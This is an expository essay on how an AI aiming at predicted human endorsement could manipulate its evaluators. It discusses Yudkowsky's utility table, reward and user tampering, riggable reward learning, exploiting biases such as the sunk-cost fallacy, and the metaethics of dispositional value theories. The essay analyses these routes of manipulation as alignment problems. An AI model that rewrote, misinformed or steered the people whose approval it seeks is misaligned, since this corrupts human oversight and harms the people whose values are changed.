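# Manipulation of endorsement by an AI that optimizes for predicted approval

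## How an AI that aims at endorsement can move its own target

Manipulation of endorsement is a problem for AI systems whose goal is to bring about whatever people would approve of. In some proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the AI predicts what people would endorse if they had full information and reasoned clearly, then acts to bring it about, rather than following a fixed list of values. To endorse an outcome here means to favour it and still favour it on reflection. The problem arises because the people, the information they have and the procedure for working out their considered opinion are all part of the world the AI acts on. An optimizer, meaning a system that searches for the plan that scores highest on a given target, can therefore raise its score either by changing the world to match what people would endorse or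 by changing what they would endorse.

Some philosophers hold that to be valuable is simply to be what people are disposed to value. If they are right, an AI that changes what people endorse may also change what is valuable. It is then hard to say what the AI has got wrong, even though changing people's endorsement in order to satisfy it looks like cheating.

### Predicted endorsement as a goal

The best-known proposal of this kind is extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) introduced in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's sense, Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extended this idea to all of a person's wishes. The AI would model someone's mind and work out what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster and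 were more the person they wished to be. It would do this for all of humanity and act where the resulting wishes agreed strongly enough. Yudkowsky meant the scheme as a starting point, to be used first to find out what procedure people would want in its place. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on a wiki about alignment, calls it far too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI.

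The idealization process is the procedure that leads from people as they are to what they would endorse under better conditions. It may be real, such as a long public deliberation, or hypothetical, in which case the AI only simulates it. The evaluator is the person, group or simulated person whose endorsement the AI forecasts. Predicted endorsement is that forecast, which the AI tries to maximize.

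One theory of value makes this target look like the right one. In *Dispositional theories of value*, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) started from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value, and refined it into a schema: something is valuable if and only if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. To complete the schema, one must specify what attitude valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence merely happens to hold or would hold however things had turned out. Lewis wrote that the completed theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology.

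An AI can learn to predict facts about psychology. Most targets a designer might give it are stand-ins for what the designer cares about, and they diverge from it when an AI optimizes for them strongly. Yudkowsky's example was an AI trained to make humans smile, which might end up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. If the dispositional theory is true, idealized endorsement is not a stand-in, because whatever people would value under ideal conditions is valuable and nothing else is. An AI that accurately predicts what people would value under those conditions therefore also predicts what is valuable. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which defends a related account of what "right" means, argues that if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI told you that after more thought you would not want to eat cows, you would have learned something about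 whether eating cows is right.

On Lewis's theory, people can still value something that is not valuable, because they can be badly placed to judge it. They can also be mistaken about how they would respond if they were better placed. Because people can make these errors, the AI has something useful to do.

### Yudkowsky's utility table

*Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the problem with this target in a small worked example. The philosopher Toby Ord had summarized Yudkowsky's view of ethics as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected the summary and explained why by imagining an AI built on the principle "Do what I want". Suppose the designers do fairly well, and the AI gives a high score only when the programmer wants something and that same thing exists. Its scores, which decision theorists call utilities,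 are as follows:

| State of the programmer | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly desires X | 20 | 0 |
| Strongly desires Y | 0 | 60 |

At the start, the programmer weakly desires X, which is hard to obtain. If the AI leaves the programmer alone, it scores 20 for producing X and 0 for producing Y, which nobody wants. As long as the AI doesn't change the programmer, its best option is to supply what they want, as intended. But the AI can also make the programmer strongly desire Y. Supplying X would then score 0 and supplying Y would score 60, so a maximizer changes what the programmer desires and supplies Y. Yudkowsky suggested that Y might be iron atoms, which are highly stable. The AI would make the programmer badly want iron atoms and then produce a great many of them.

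Trying to rewrite the programmer can have the higher expected score even if the attempt will probably fail. Suppose the AI tries to rewrite the programmer, produces Y, and scores 0 if the rewriting fails. If the rewriting succeeds with probability p, the expected score is 60p, which is more than the original programmer's 20 when p is greater than one third. Successful rewriting also scores higher when strong desires count no more than weak ones. The figures of 20 and 60 fit a rule of one point per unit for a weak desire and two for a strong one. If every desire earned one point per unit, the rewritten programmer would still be worth 30 and the original 20, because Y is easier to make. Yudkowsky also argued that no patch can fix a design of this kind, which bears on whether anything can protect an evaluator from an optimizer.

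The score is a function U(d, o), where d is what the programmer desires and o is the outcome. The designers intended the AI to search over outcomes with d held at its present value, which gives a maximum of 20, but they built it to search over both d and o, which gives a maximum of 60. Arbital's *User maximization* states the general principle that if the user's instructions are a variable inside the formula that the AI maximizes, rather than a constant outside it, the designers have told the AI to optimize the user.

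The table concerns plain desire, and the same problem can arise if the AI aims at what the programmer would endorse with full information and a clear head. This idealization would sometimes remove the craving for iron atoms, for instance if the craving rested on a false belief about what iron can do. But idealization starts from the dispositions the person already has. If the AI gives the programmer a desire for iron that no fact or argument would dislodge, the idealized programmer wants iron too. The rows of the table then become "would endorse X on reflection" and "would endorse Y on reflection", and the arithmetic stays the same.

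Yudkowsky noticed a form of this problem in 2004. His proposal has the AI look ahead to what people will later value, but the AI's own output is one of the main influences on that future. He wrote that he was still working out what order to evaluate things in to avoid an infinite recursion. Arbital makes the related point that one cannot simply ask an AI to forecast what civilization will think in a thousand years, because the AI itself affects the answer.

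Yudkowsky's evidence that the rewritten programmer is a bad outcome was that we do not call a future good merely because the people in it want something and have it. If we did, he wrote, we would be glad to have an AI alter us to want something easy to get. A commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* doubted this, pointing out that people who study ascetic philosophies do try to want what is easy to get, and that few would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader answered that such people change their instrumental values, the things they want for the sake of something else, but keep their ultimate values. That reply fits the juice, which a person drinks for health or pleasure in any case. It fits the ascetic less well, since some ascetics do seem to change what they care about most. So the observation is weaker than Yudkowsky made it, although the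 ascetic and the juice drinker, unlike the programmer, choose to be changed.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem by comparing two calculators. Someone presses "2", "+" and "3" on each. The first is designed to answer "What is 2 + 3?" and is right only if it displays 5. The second is designed to answer "What does this calculator output when you press '2', '+' and '3'?". Any number it displays is correct, whether 5, 7 or 4,000, because displaying a number makes that number the answer. The second calculator therefore cannot make a mistake or find anything out.

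In Yudkowsky's view, people who wonder what they ought to do are like the calculator that adds. They believe their question has an answer that their own decision does not create, and he held that "right" names such a fixed question. The AI in the table is like the calculator that reports its own output, because it aims to supply whatever the programmer ends up wanting and also influences what that is.

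The comparison also explains why a careful designer might build the wrong machine. Yudkowsky imagined the adding calculator trying to construct an AI to help it with its sum. The calculator's question is too complicated to print out, so it tells the AI to look inside the calculator and find the question there. That instruction is sensible, but it is tempting to implement it by rewarding the AI whenever the calculator asks some question and the AI answers it. The AI can then earn full reward by getting the calculator to ask something easy.

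The analogy understates the danger in one respect. A calculator that reports its own output gives an arbitrary answer, because nothing makes one number better than another. But the AI in the table has an incentive to steer the programmer towards whatever it can supply most easily and reliably, and this incentive grows with the gap between what people now want and what is easy to supply.

### Four routes of influence

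An AI can move its target in other ways than by rewriting a programmer's desires. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general condition for when such an incentive can exist. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. Such a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. The system can therefore have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from its actions to its reward. Such a path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. When the reward is predicted endorsement, the path runs through the evaluator, and the AI can intervene on it in four ways.

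In the utility table, the AI moves its target by changing people's dispositions. A more ordinary example is a recommender system, which selects news stories or videos for each user. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) analyses programs that can increase their expected reward by influencing what their users are interested in. Such a system might show someone more and more stories of one sort until their interest grew, making further stories of that sort more likely to earn reward.

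An AI can also gain endorsement without changing people's dispositions, by controlling the information or conditions under which they judge. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated world in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of a goal area, and it can see only four squares at a time. Some squares on the grid let the agent add a fake diamond to its own view. It gets the highest reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, although the standard that diamonds are good has not changed. An AI can even mislead human evaluators without falsehoods, by choosing which truths to tell them. Yudkowsky remarked in the discussion beneath *Morality as Fixed Computation* that there are some AIs he would not trust to tell him true facts.

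An AI can also influence the idealization process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines systems that learn their goal while already pursuing it. Its running example is a child who chooses a career by asking one parent and adopting the answer. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is the goal. If the parents agree and the child doesn't know their view, the child can learn it by asking either one. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", a child who wants the larger reward will ask the mother. The child has then chosen the goal while appearing to learn it, even though nobody lied or changed the parents' opinions. The paper calls such a process riggable because the learner's actions affect which goal it can expect to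 end up with.

Idealized endorsement offers far more choices than two parents do. People who hear the same arguments in a different order may reach different conclusions, as Yudkowsky noted in reply to a commenter on his post. He worried about a superintelligence searching through huge numbers of possible sequences of arguments. If the AI has any say in which sequence counts as "thinking it through", it can look for one that ends in approval of something easy to achieve.

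An AI can also leave the people, their information and the procedure unchanged, and select options that win approval for bad reasons. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes a recommender system that aims to keep users engaged. Its best policy might be to nudge them into a long series of videos and rely on the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it. The system exploits a weakness that viewers already had, and leaves it unchanged, by offering something the weakness leads them to accept. Watch time is a much cruder target than considered endorsement, but an AI could similarly exploit any bias that survives the idealization process.

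Everitt and colleagues make parallel distinctions for reward, separating tampering with the function that assigns the reward, tampering with that function's inputs, and "gaming" a flawed function. Changing people's dispositions and altering the idealization process both correspond to tampering with the function. Controlling what people see corresponds to tampering with the inputs, and exploiting an unchanged weakness corresponds to gaming. These categories overlap, since Everitt and colleagues also count input tampering as a kind of gaming. The parallel is still useful because a safeguard on one route can leave another open. For example, locking the evaluator's values in place would not protect viewers who fall for the sunk-cost fallacy.

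An AI can take any of these routes without hostile intentions. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky describes the incentive to manipulate users as the default for any AI whose plans involve them, because an AI that takes instructions will forecast greater success when it gets easier ones, unless designers prevent this.

### Manipulation and prediction error

An AI that aims at predicted endorsement can also fail simply by forecasting badly. Arbital explains extrapolated volition with a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has only lemonade. You guess that she would want lemonade if she knew this, so you bring it. If she in fact detests lemonade, your forecast of her endorsement was wrong, and you have served her worse than if you had asked. But if you first slip something into her water that makes her crave lemonade, and then pour her a glass, your forecast will be right. She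 will want the lemonade, and if the craving is deep enough, she will still want it however much she learns about the refrigerator.

Better data and a better model of the friend would fix the bad guess but would not stop the drugging. They would probably make the drugging more effective, because changing a person in a chosen direction requires an accurate understanding of how that person works.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* offers a formal test that helps distinguish a recommender that exploits its influence over users from one that merely misjudges their tastes. The test compares the policy the recommender has learned, meaning its rule for what to show in each situation, with the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies choose differently in any situation, the recommender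 is exploiting its influence. A system that merely misjudges tastes would tend to do so in both cases.

The test detects only changes in later preferences, so it would pass a system that exploited the sunk-cost fallacy without changing its users' tastes. It also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A system could fail for showing someone an introductory lecture so that they would come to enjoy harder ones.

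A powerful search makes error and manipulation harder to tell apart in practice. An AI that compares a vast number of plans will tend to pick ones whose endorsement it has overestimated, because those plans look best. This can resemble exploiting a bias, since in both cases the AI proposes a plan that seems excellent but isn't. The people concerned would reject a plan whose endorsement the AI had overestimated, so the AI would miss its own target, but it would meet that target if it exploited a bias that survives the idealization process, because they would then approve the plan.

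A manipulative AI can therefore fully meet the standard its designers gave it. The objection can't be simply that it influenced people, because telling Fred which box holds the diamond also influences him, and the proposal is meant to account for changes like that. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky approved of learning a new fact and disapproved of being given a drug, but he also granted that calling some influences valid was itself a moral judgment. A theory of what is valuable that relies on such judgments must explain where they come from.

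The schematic dispositional theory does not supply the explanation. After the rewriting, the programmer may be fully informed, think clearly, and still want iron atoms above everything else. Whether iron atoms are then valuable depends on how one fills the gaps in Lewis's schema, especially whether "we" are people as they were or people as the AI has made them, and whether the conditions still count as ideal. Lewis denied that his own version implied that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, though he conceded that it "comes too close for comfort". Accounts of manipulated endorsement divide over the question he found uncomfortable. If endorsement under ideal conditions makes things valuable, and the AI has correctly forecast that endorsement and delivered what it forecast, what has the AI got wrong?

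## The view that changed endorsement is changed value, so nothing has gone wrong

The conclusion that the AI may have got nothing wrong follows naturally from a non-rigid version of the dispositional theory, on which the dispositions people have in an outcome settle what is valuable in that outcome. On a rigid version, one fixed set of dispositions settles what is valuable in every outcome. If Yudkowsky's AI leaves the programmer alone, X is valuable and the AI supplies it. If the AI rewrites the programmer so thoroughly that the desire for iron atoms survives full information and clear thinking, iron atoms are valuable and the AI supplies those, so the programmer gets something valuable in either case.

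### Why value might follow dispositions

Philosophers call theories of this kind response-dependent because they identify a property such as wrongness with a disposition to produce a certain response in certain beings under certain conditions. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, explains their appeal. These theories ground morality in the concerns of beings with minds, so they need no mysterious external properties to determine what we should do. They also allow that everyone could be mistaken at once. Someone drawn to the theory for these reasons has some reason to prefer the non-rigid version. In a world where everybody has come to care about iron, nobody has the old concerns, and judging that world by them looks much like applying the external standard the theory was meant to avoid.

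A defender can also deny that we can rank the old dispositions above the new from a neutral standpoint. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, quotes John McDowell's formulation that one cannot rank different sensibilities by asking which has better reasons for its responses. Koons gives the example of pistachio ice cream, which one person can enjoy and another dislike without either being wrong. He thinks morality is not like ice cream and counts the comparison against the theory, but a defender can accept the comparison. Any argument that the programmer's old desires were better must start from something somebody is disposed to value, and the rewritten programmer would start from something else.

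Koons also attacks what he calls "the myth of the innocent disposition", the idea that people share a common stock of dispositions that would lead them to the same verdicts if everyone were fully informed. Upbringing, moral education and earlier commitments shape what anyone would endorse, even under ideal conditions. Someone committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating animals after learning every relevant fact, while someone else might not object to killing them painlessly for food. Koons concludes that the theory cannot pick out the right dispositions without first assuming which moral beliefs ought to have shaped them. The defender of the non-rigid view concludes instead that, since no endorsement is free of outside influence, such influence cannot be enough to make an endorsement false. By this reasoning, an AI can give someone a real value, just as a childhood among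 vegetarians can.

This argument answers anyone who objects only that the AI caused the endorsement, but it doesn't show that every way of causing an endorsement is equally good. An AI that optimizes for predicted approval may search through millions of possible influences for the one that makes a person easiest to please, and parents do not usually choose how to raise a child that way.

The non-rigid view also fits the way people's desires change over a lifetime. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on theories of well-being, considers the alternative of judging each change by the desires a person had before it. People tend to pursue what they desire, so losing a desire usually makes its object less likely to come about. Almost every change is therefore a loss by the standard of the old desires, and the paper infers that, by this standard, we should never have abandoned the desires we had as children,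 which few people believe. If the later self has as much authority as the earlier one in ordinary life, the defender can ask why the rewritten programmer should have less.

### Egan's relativism

People differ in what they are disposed to value, and an AI that changes some people's dispositions can add to the differences. This is awkward for any dispositional theory of value. If something is valuable only when everyone is disposed to value it, perhaps nothing is valuable. If what is valuable instead depends on the person or group, people who seem to disagree about value may only be talking about different things.

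*What Kind of Relativism is Right for You* (Egan 2021) describes a form of relativism that avoids both results, called de se ("about oneself") relativism. Most beliefs are about what the world is like, so if the belief that snow is white is true for one person, it is true for everyone. But someone who believes they are hungry attributes hunger to themselves, and one person can be right to do that where another would be wrong. Egan treats judgments of taste the same way. Anyone who sincerely accepts that Vegemite is tasty attributes to themselves something like a disposition to enjoy it. Similarly, someone who judged that iron atoms are valuable would be attributing to themselves a disposition to value them under ideal conditions, so the rewritten programmer would be right to make this judgment and the original programmer would be wrong.

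Egan compares his view with relationalism, on which a word like "valuable" stands for a relation, such as being valuable to people of a certain sort. On that view, the two programmers think different things about iron and are both right, but they don't contradict each other. On Egan's de se relativism, their judgments are incompatible even though neither programmer has made a mistake. Egan also distinguishes his view from John MacFarlane's relativism, which concerns language, especially when speakers must take back what they have said. On MacFarlane's account, speakers can be right to assert something and later have to retract it because their standards have changed. The programmer could correctly announce on Monday that iron atoms are not worth having and have to withdraw the remark on Tuesday after the rewriting, although nothing about iron has changed.

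On Egan's view, something about the person who judges makes a value judgment true, and no state of the world makes it true for everybody. So nobody can say, from a standpoint independent of both programmers, which of them is right about iron.

This kind of relativism supports the AI less than it seems to, because it makes the truth of a value judgment depend on who makes it, not on where or when the thing judged exists. The original programmer can correctly judge the future full of iron worthless, even before it arrives, and the rewritten programmer can just as correctly judge it splendid. The rewritten programmer can therefore truly say that nothing has gone wrong, and the original programmer that something has, but a relativist cannot accept either claim as a neutral verdict.

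### The objection from depraved reactions

Koons quotes Lewis's observation that we might have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value seasickness and petty sleaze above all else. It seemed wrong to Lewis to conclude that these would then have been values. Vallentyne raises the same objection to an account on which an action is wrong if members of the agent's own society, at the time of the action, would disapprove of it. Different laws of nature, a mutation or something in the atmosphere might make the members of some society approve of torture for fun. In that society, the account would then permit it. Vallentyne calls this result "crazy", because we want to say that such people are depraved and that their approval is irrelevant.

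An optimizer could take the place of the strange atmosphere. It would not favor depravity in particular, since it would look for whatever is easiest to supply, and that might be something as harmless as iron. But if suffering were easy to supply, the theory would give the AI no reason not to make people approve of it.

Vallentyne partly defends the non-rigid account. He distinguishes judging an action by the agent's own beliefs and values from judging it by the facts of the situation, and he thinks people do and should make both kinds of judgment. The non-rigid account is not clearly implausible for judgments from the agent's perspective. A torturer in the depraved society acts in accordance with everything he and his neighbours value, and this can matter when deciding, for example, how much to blame him. Vallentyne thinks the account fails for judgments made from outside the agent's perspective.

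The defence gives little help in the case of the AI, because the judgment at issue there is made from outside. The designers want to know whether the AI produced a good outcome when it rewrote the programmer to hoard iron, not whether he now acts reasonably by his own standards.

Vallentyne's other suggestion is to idealize people's dispositions in part, by asking how the members of a society would respond if they were, for instance, fully informed, fully rational and benevolent. The account remains non-rigid as long as people's actual dispositions still make some difference to the answer. A benevolent person would presumably not approve of torture for fun, so the worst cases disappear. But the requirement of benevolence needs a justification, and a defender who believes that no standpoint ranks one set of dispositions above another will struggle to give one. Benevolence also does nothing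 about the iron. A programmer can be kind, rational and well informed and still want iron atoms more than anything else. A theory can therefore escape the objection from depravity without having anything to say against manipulation. (Vallentyne argues that fixing the relevant dispositions once and for all would remove the depraved cases altogether, though at the price of making morality objective after all.)

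### What makes things valuable and what to maximize

Even if the defender accepts all of this, torture included, it doesn't follow that an AI should change people to suit what it can supply. "Whatever people endorse in an outcome is valuable in that outcome" is a claim about what makes things valuable, not an instruction to produce outcomes in which people endorse what exists. Similarly, whether an act is legal depends on the laws of the place where someone does it, but a person who cares about legality has no duty to abolish laws so that more acts become legal.

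Call the programmer's original dispositions d₀ and the rewritten ones d₁. In the utility table, the best outcome scores 20 by the standard of d₀ and 60 by the standard of d₁. The non-rigid theory implies that d₀ determines what is valuable in an outcome where the programmer still has d₀, and that d₁ determines it where he has d₁. To conclude that the AI should rewrite him, one has to compare the 20 with the 60, even though they come from different standards. This requires a premise the theory doesn't supply, namely that one should add up the value in each outcome by that outcome's own standard, treat the totals as amounts on one scale, and choose the outcome with the largest total.

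Parfit (1984) showed how a theory based on desires can lead someone towards this premise. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, he imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. Whichever he chose, he would never regret it. If we judge only by the preferences he has in the alternative he actually chooses, each evening would have been better than the other, which is a contradiction. One response is that neither is better, but Parfit finds this implausible if he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have stayed at home. He concludes that such a theory should also take account of the preferences he would have had in the other alternatives, and count as best the alternative in which his strongest preferences are fulfilled. This reasoning seems harmless when applied to two pleasant evenings, but it also favours the programmer who strongly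 desires Y over the one who weakly desires X.

Preference utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that satisfies people's preferences most overall, are the most likely to accept the premise. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke points out that this principle alone doesn't favor changing the world to fit a preference over changing the preference itself, although people usually take it to mean changing the world. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, one can give her an apple or make her want the banana. Zinke defends a view she calls liberal preference utilitarianism, which permits both. Her examples make changing preferences look ordinary. When a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents encourage her to take up painting or sport instead. When a couple can afford only one honeymoon and he wants the sea but she wants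 the mountains, a friend tries to change one of their minds.

But Zinke also describes a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, a person who enters the machine comes to want very badly for it to be even. Liberal preference utilitarianism implies that everyone should enter the machine and put everyone else into it, a conclusion Zinke finds hard to accept. People's preference for keeping the preferences they have would not block this conclusion, because the machine could change that higher-order preference first. Changing the others would then go against nobody's wishes. Zinke considers a rule that one should satisfy existing preferences where possible and change them only as a last resort, but she finds no way to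 justify it on purely preference-utilitarian grounds, because the obvious reasons for it appeal to something else, such as autonomy.

Someone can hold the non-rigid theory and reject the premise. *Inducing Desire Satisfactions*, a 2008 blog post, traces much of the premise's appeal to an ambiguity in the sentence "we want to get what we want". The sentence is trivially true if it means that we want to get the particular things we now want. It is much more doubtful if it means that we want to have satisfied wants, whatever they are for. On the doubtful reading, someone could do you a favour by giving you a strong desire to count blades of grass, together with access to a lawn. A reader objected in the comments that parents do want their children to get whatever they turn out to want, and that people planning for retirement wish the same for their future selves. The post's author replied that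 we wish this only because we expect later desires to grow out of present ones. Hardly any parent would let a mad scientist turn a child into a blissful grass-counter. That reply seems right about parents, but it relies on what people now care about, so it explains why we reject the premise without showing that the grass-counter would be mistaken to accept it.

The same ambiguity divides philosophers who study well-being. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2018) distinguishes the "object view" from the "combo view". Suppose Ronnie wants to dance. On the object view, the good thing is that he dances, and his desire explains why dancing is good for him. On the combo view, the good thing is the combination of his wanting to dance and his dancing. Someone who holds the combo view therefore has an obvious reason to create new desires and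 satisfy them. van Roojen (1996) reviewed a dialogue in which Österberg located intrinsic value in the satisfaction of preferences, while Rabinowicz located it in the states that people prefer.

Van Weelden argues for the object view, partly because it matches what Ronnie himself cares about, which is dancing. But adopting it is not enough to stop the AI because, as he notes, the two views may agree completely on how well off any given person is. An AI that measures each possible Ronnie's well-being by that Ronnie's own desires and chooses the one with the most will still pick a Ronnie who wants whatever is easy to provide. To avoid this, a defender has to give up both the packages and the comparison of well-being across possible Ronnies.

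### The addictive drug and the easily satisfied desire

Another of Parfit's cases tests what happens if one keeps the comparison. Someone proposes to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The injections will bring no pleasure, but you will always have ample supplies, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

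Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up all of a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, and subtracts the unfulfilled ones. You want not to be an addict, and later you want to be cured, and both desires go unfulfilled. Suppose together they count for 100 points against the drug, and each morning's satisfied craving counts for 10 in its favor. After eleven mornings the addiction has made your life better, and it makes it better still every day after that. Parfit finds this unbelievable. He considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, but someone in severe pain would prefer not to have the desire for it to end, and it would be absurd to conclude that the pain isn't bad for them. His solution is to count only global preferences, which are about some part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life. You would prefer not to become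 an addict and, once addicted, you would prefer to stop. The morning cravings aren't counted separately because you have already taken them into account in forming these preferences.

This protects you from the drug because you would regret the addiction. Similarly, an AI that aims at considered endorsement rather than bare desire would gain nothing by inducing cravings that people reject on reflection. But a more thorough intervention could also change the global preference, so that you were wholeheartedly glad to be an addict and thought your former reluctance was a failure of imagination. Each life would then be endorsed by the version of you who lived it, as with the party and *King Lear*, and the choice between them would again depend on the strength of the preferences. Counting only global preferences therefore rules out shallow manipulation but gives an optimizer a reason to manipulate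 more deeply.

The philosopher Richard Arneson has raised a related objection to desire theories. If satisfying desires is what makes a life go well, people can improve their lives by acquiring desires that are easy to satisfy. *The Desire Machine* extends this objection to an extreme case. Suppose someone can acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Each desire is as good as the other by its own standard, but the desire to take up woodworking is far more likely to be satisfied, which seems to make it the better one to acquire. Desires that the world has already satisfied would be better still. The machine of the title therefore alters people's brains so that they want everything that happens. They lose any motive to act and become lethargic.

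Idealizing the new desires might not remove them, just as it does not remove a deep enough craving for iron. Zinke explicitly applies her argument for changing preferences to ideal preferences too.

*The Desire Machine* examines two replies. The first is that a change of desire is rational only if it makes a person's desires more coherent, which entering the machine would not do. But an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five, and Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia cohered well with his other desires. The reply also shows only that one ought not to enter the machine. The person inside would still count as better off than the person outside. The second reply is that satisfying a more fitting desire, meaning one with a more worthwhile object, does a person more good. This explains why life in the machine goes badly, but only by adding a standard that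 doesn't come from anyone's actual desires, and the non-rigid theorist set out to avoid such standards.

### What a defender can say against manipulation

The defender's best response is to reject the extra premise. What is valuable in an outcome then depends on the people in it, but this implies nothing about which people to create. The AI in the utility table therefore has no justification for rewriting the programmer. Its designers gave it the objective of maximizing satisfied desire across all possible programmers, which the dispositional theory does not require.

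A defender can also object to many particular manipulations. On this view, endorsement never made anything valuable if it rests on a false belief or if people would withdraw it after thinking clearly. People who would regret the change afterwards, as Parfit's addict does, can condemn it by the standards they would hold with or without it. A defender who follows Egan can add that people who foresee the rewriting now are right to judge it bad. They can refuse to build such an AI, or switch it off, without permission from the people it would have created.

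These objections no longer apply once an intervention is deep and complete. If the rewritten programmer would endorse iron atoms after any amount of reflection, the defender must accept that the programmer is not mistaken in being grateful to the AI and has overlooked nothing. The defender must also accept that the programmer's earlier objections had no more authority than his present thanks. The same goes for a society that an AI has brought to approve of torture, unless the defender adds a separate requirement, such as benevolence.

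Giving up the premise also creates a practical problem. Almost anything an AI powerful enough to reshape a society does will change what people value, even building schools or curing a disease. The AI then has to choose between outcomes in which people would judge by different standards, and without the premise, the non-rigid theory provides no way to compare them. One could compare them by asking which values people would like to have. Voorhoeve proposes a similar measure of welfare, based on a person's preferences about both their circumstances and what sort of preferences to have. But he finds that this measure runs into great difficulties if those wider preferences can change, and an optimizer could change them.

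## The view that value is fixed by the dispositions people have now

A rigid version of the dispositional theory judges every outcome by one set of dispositions, whatever the people in that outcome are like, so it allows the comparison that the non-rigid version lacks. If the set is the one Yudkowsky's programmer had before the AI rewrote him, a future full of iron atoms is worthless, even if everyone living in it would endorse it on reflection. By that standard, the AI has made a plain mistake, because it has produced a great deal of something that isn't good. Whether a theorist is entitled to this verdict depends on which dispositions the theory fixes and why.

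### Adding the word "actually"

López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, sets out formulas for both versions. With "ideal conditions" in place of his own phrase for the conditions of judgment, they are:

- Non-rigid: x is good if and only if we are disposed to value x under ideal conditions.
- Rigid: x is good if and only if we, as we actually are, are disposed to value x under ideal conditions, as those conditions actually are.

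The formulas give the same results for the actual world but different results for other possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. Suppose the programmer in fact wants X, and imagine a world in which he grew up wanting Y instead. In the non-rigid formula, "we" refers to people as they are in the imagined world, so Y is good there. In the rigid formula, "as we actually are" refers to people in the actual world, so Y is no better in the imagined world than it is here, and the people who love it there are mistaken about its value.

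In the utility table, Y scored 60 once the programmer had come to want it. If his original dispositions are the standard, X is worth 20 and Y is worth nothing, whichever he currently wants, so changing his desires no longer raises the score.

López de Sa tests which formula captures an ordinary word by asking how we would describe an imagined world in which people respond differently. *The Simpsons* is funny, but hardly anyone thinks it would still have been funny if everyone's sense of humour had been so different that nobody was disposed to laugh at it. This suggests that "funny" is non-rigid. López de Sa believes that "good" works the same way. His example is a lie someone told him, which he is disposed to value on reflection. He thinks the lie would not have been good if he had been stricter about honesty. He admits that many people report the opposite intuition and that his argument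 does not refute their view.

A forgivable lie is also a mild example. People who think a change in our sense of humour would change what is funny may still agree with Vallentyne that torture for fun would be wrong in a society that approved of it. Perhaps we use some value words rigidly but not others. If so, an AI that wrote worse jokes and altered people to laugh at them would have made its jokes funny, but an AI that made people approve of cruelty would not have made cruelty right.

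### "Right" as a fixed question

Yudkowsky arrives at a similar position without talking about possible worlds. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he proposes that the word "right" names a fixed question, or perhaps a fixed framework. Part of the question is what will save my friends and my people from getting hurt, and how we can all have more fun and more control over our own lives. He thinks it has around a thousand other parts and nobody can write it out in full. To say "I should do X" is to say that X answers this question.

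The question doesn't refer to what the person asking it will decide or want. Yudkowsky therefore rejected Ord's summary, which appealed to what a fully informed person would attempt. A fully informed lover of iron would attempt to make iron, but making iron doesn't save anyone from getting hurt. The rewritten programmer is now asking a different question.

The view allows people to change their minds. Yudkowsky accepts that moral arguments can change our ultimate values, and even what we count as a moral argument, as long as all the changes develop from a particular starting point. Someone who gives up meat after thinking about animal pain may have discovered what their own moral question already implied. The view therefore fixes a starting point and its standards for good argument, and today's opinions can be wrong by those standards.

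The words "grow out of" need explaining, because the programmer's love of iron also has a history that begins with his old self. A natural proposal is that each change must be an improvement by the standards the person held just before it. This rules out a drug that the programmer would have refused, but it may not rule out a long series of small steps, each acceptable to the person when he takes it, that leaves him with values he would have found appalling at the start.

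### Lewis on who "we" are and whether the equivalence could fail

Yudkowsky speaks of "my people", and Lewis of what "we" are disposed to value, so both need to say who belongs to the group. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that for Lewis the answer may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. In the limiting case, someone who calls a thing valuable speaks only for himself. López de Sa reads Lewis's "we" as everyone who has exactly the speaker's dispositions on the matter at issue.

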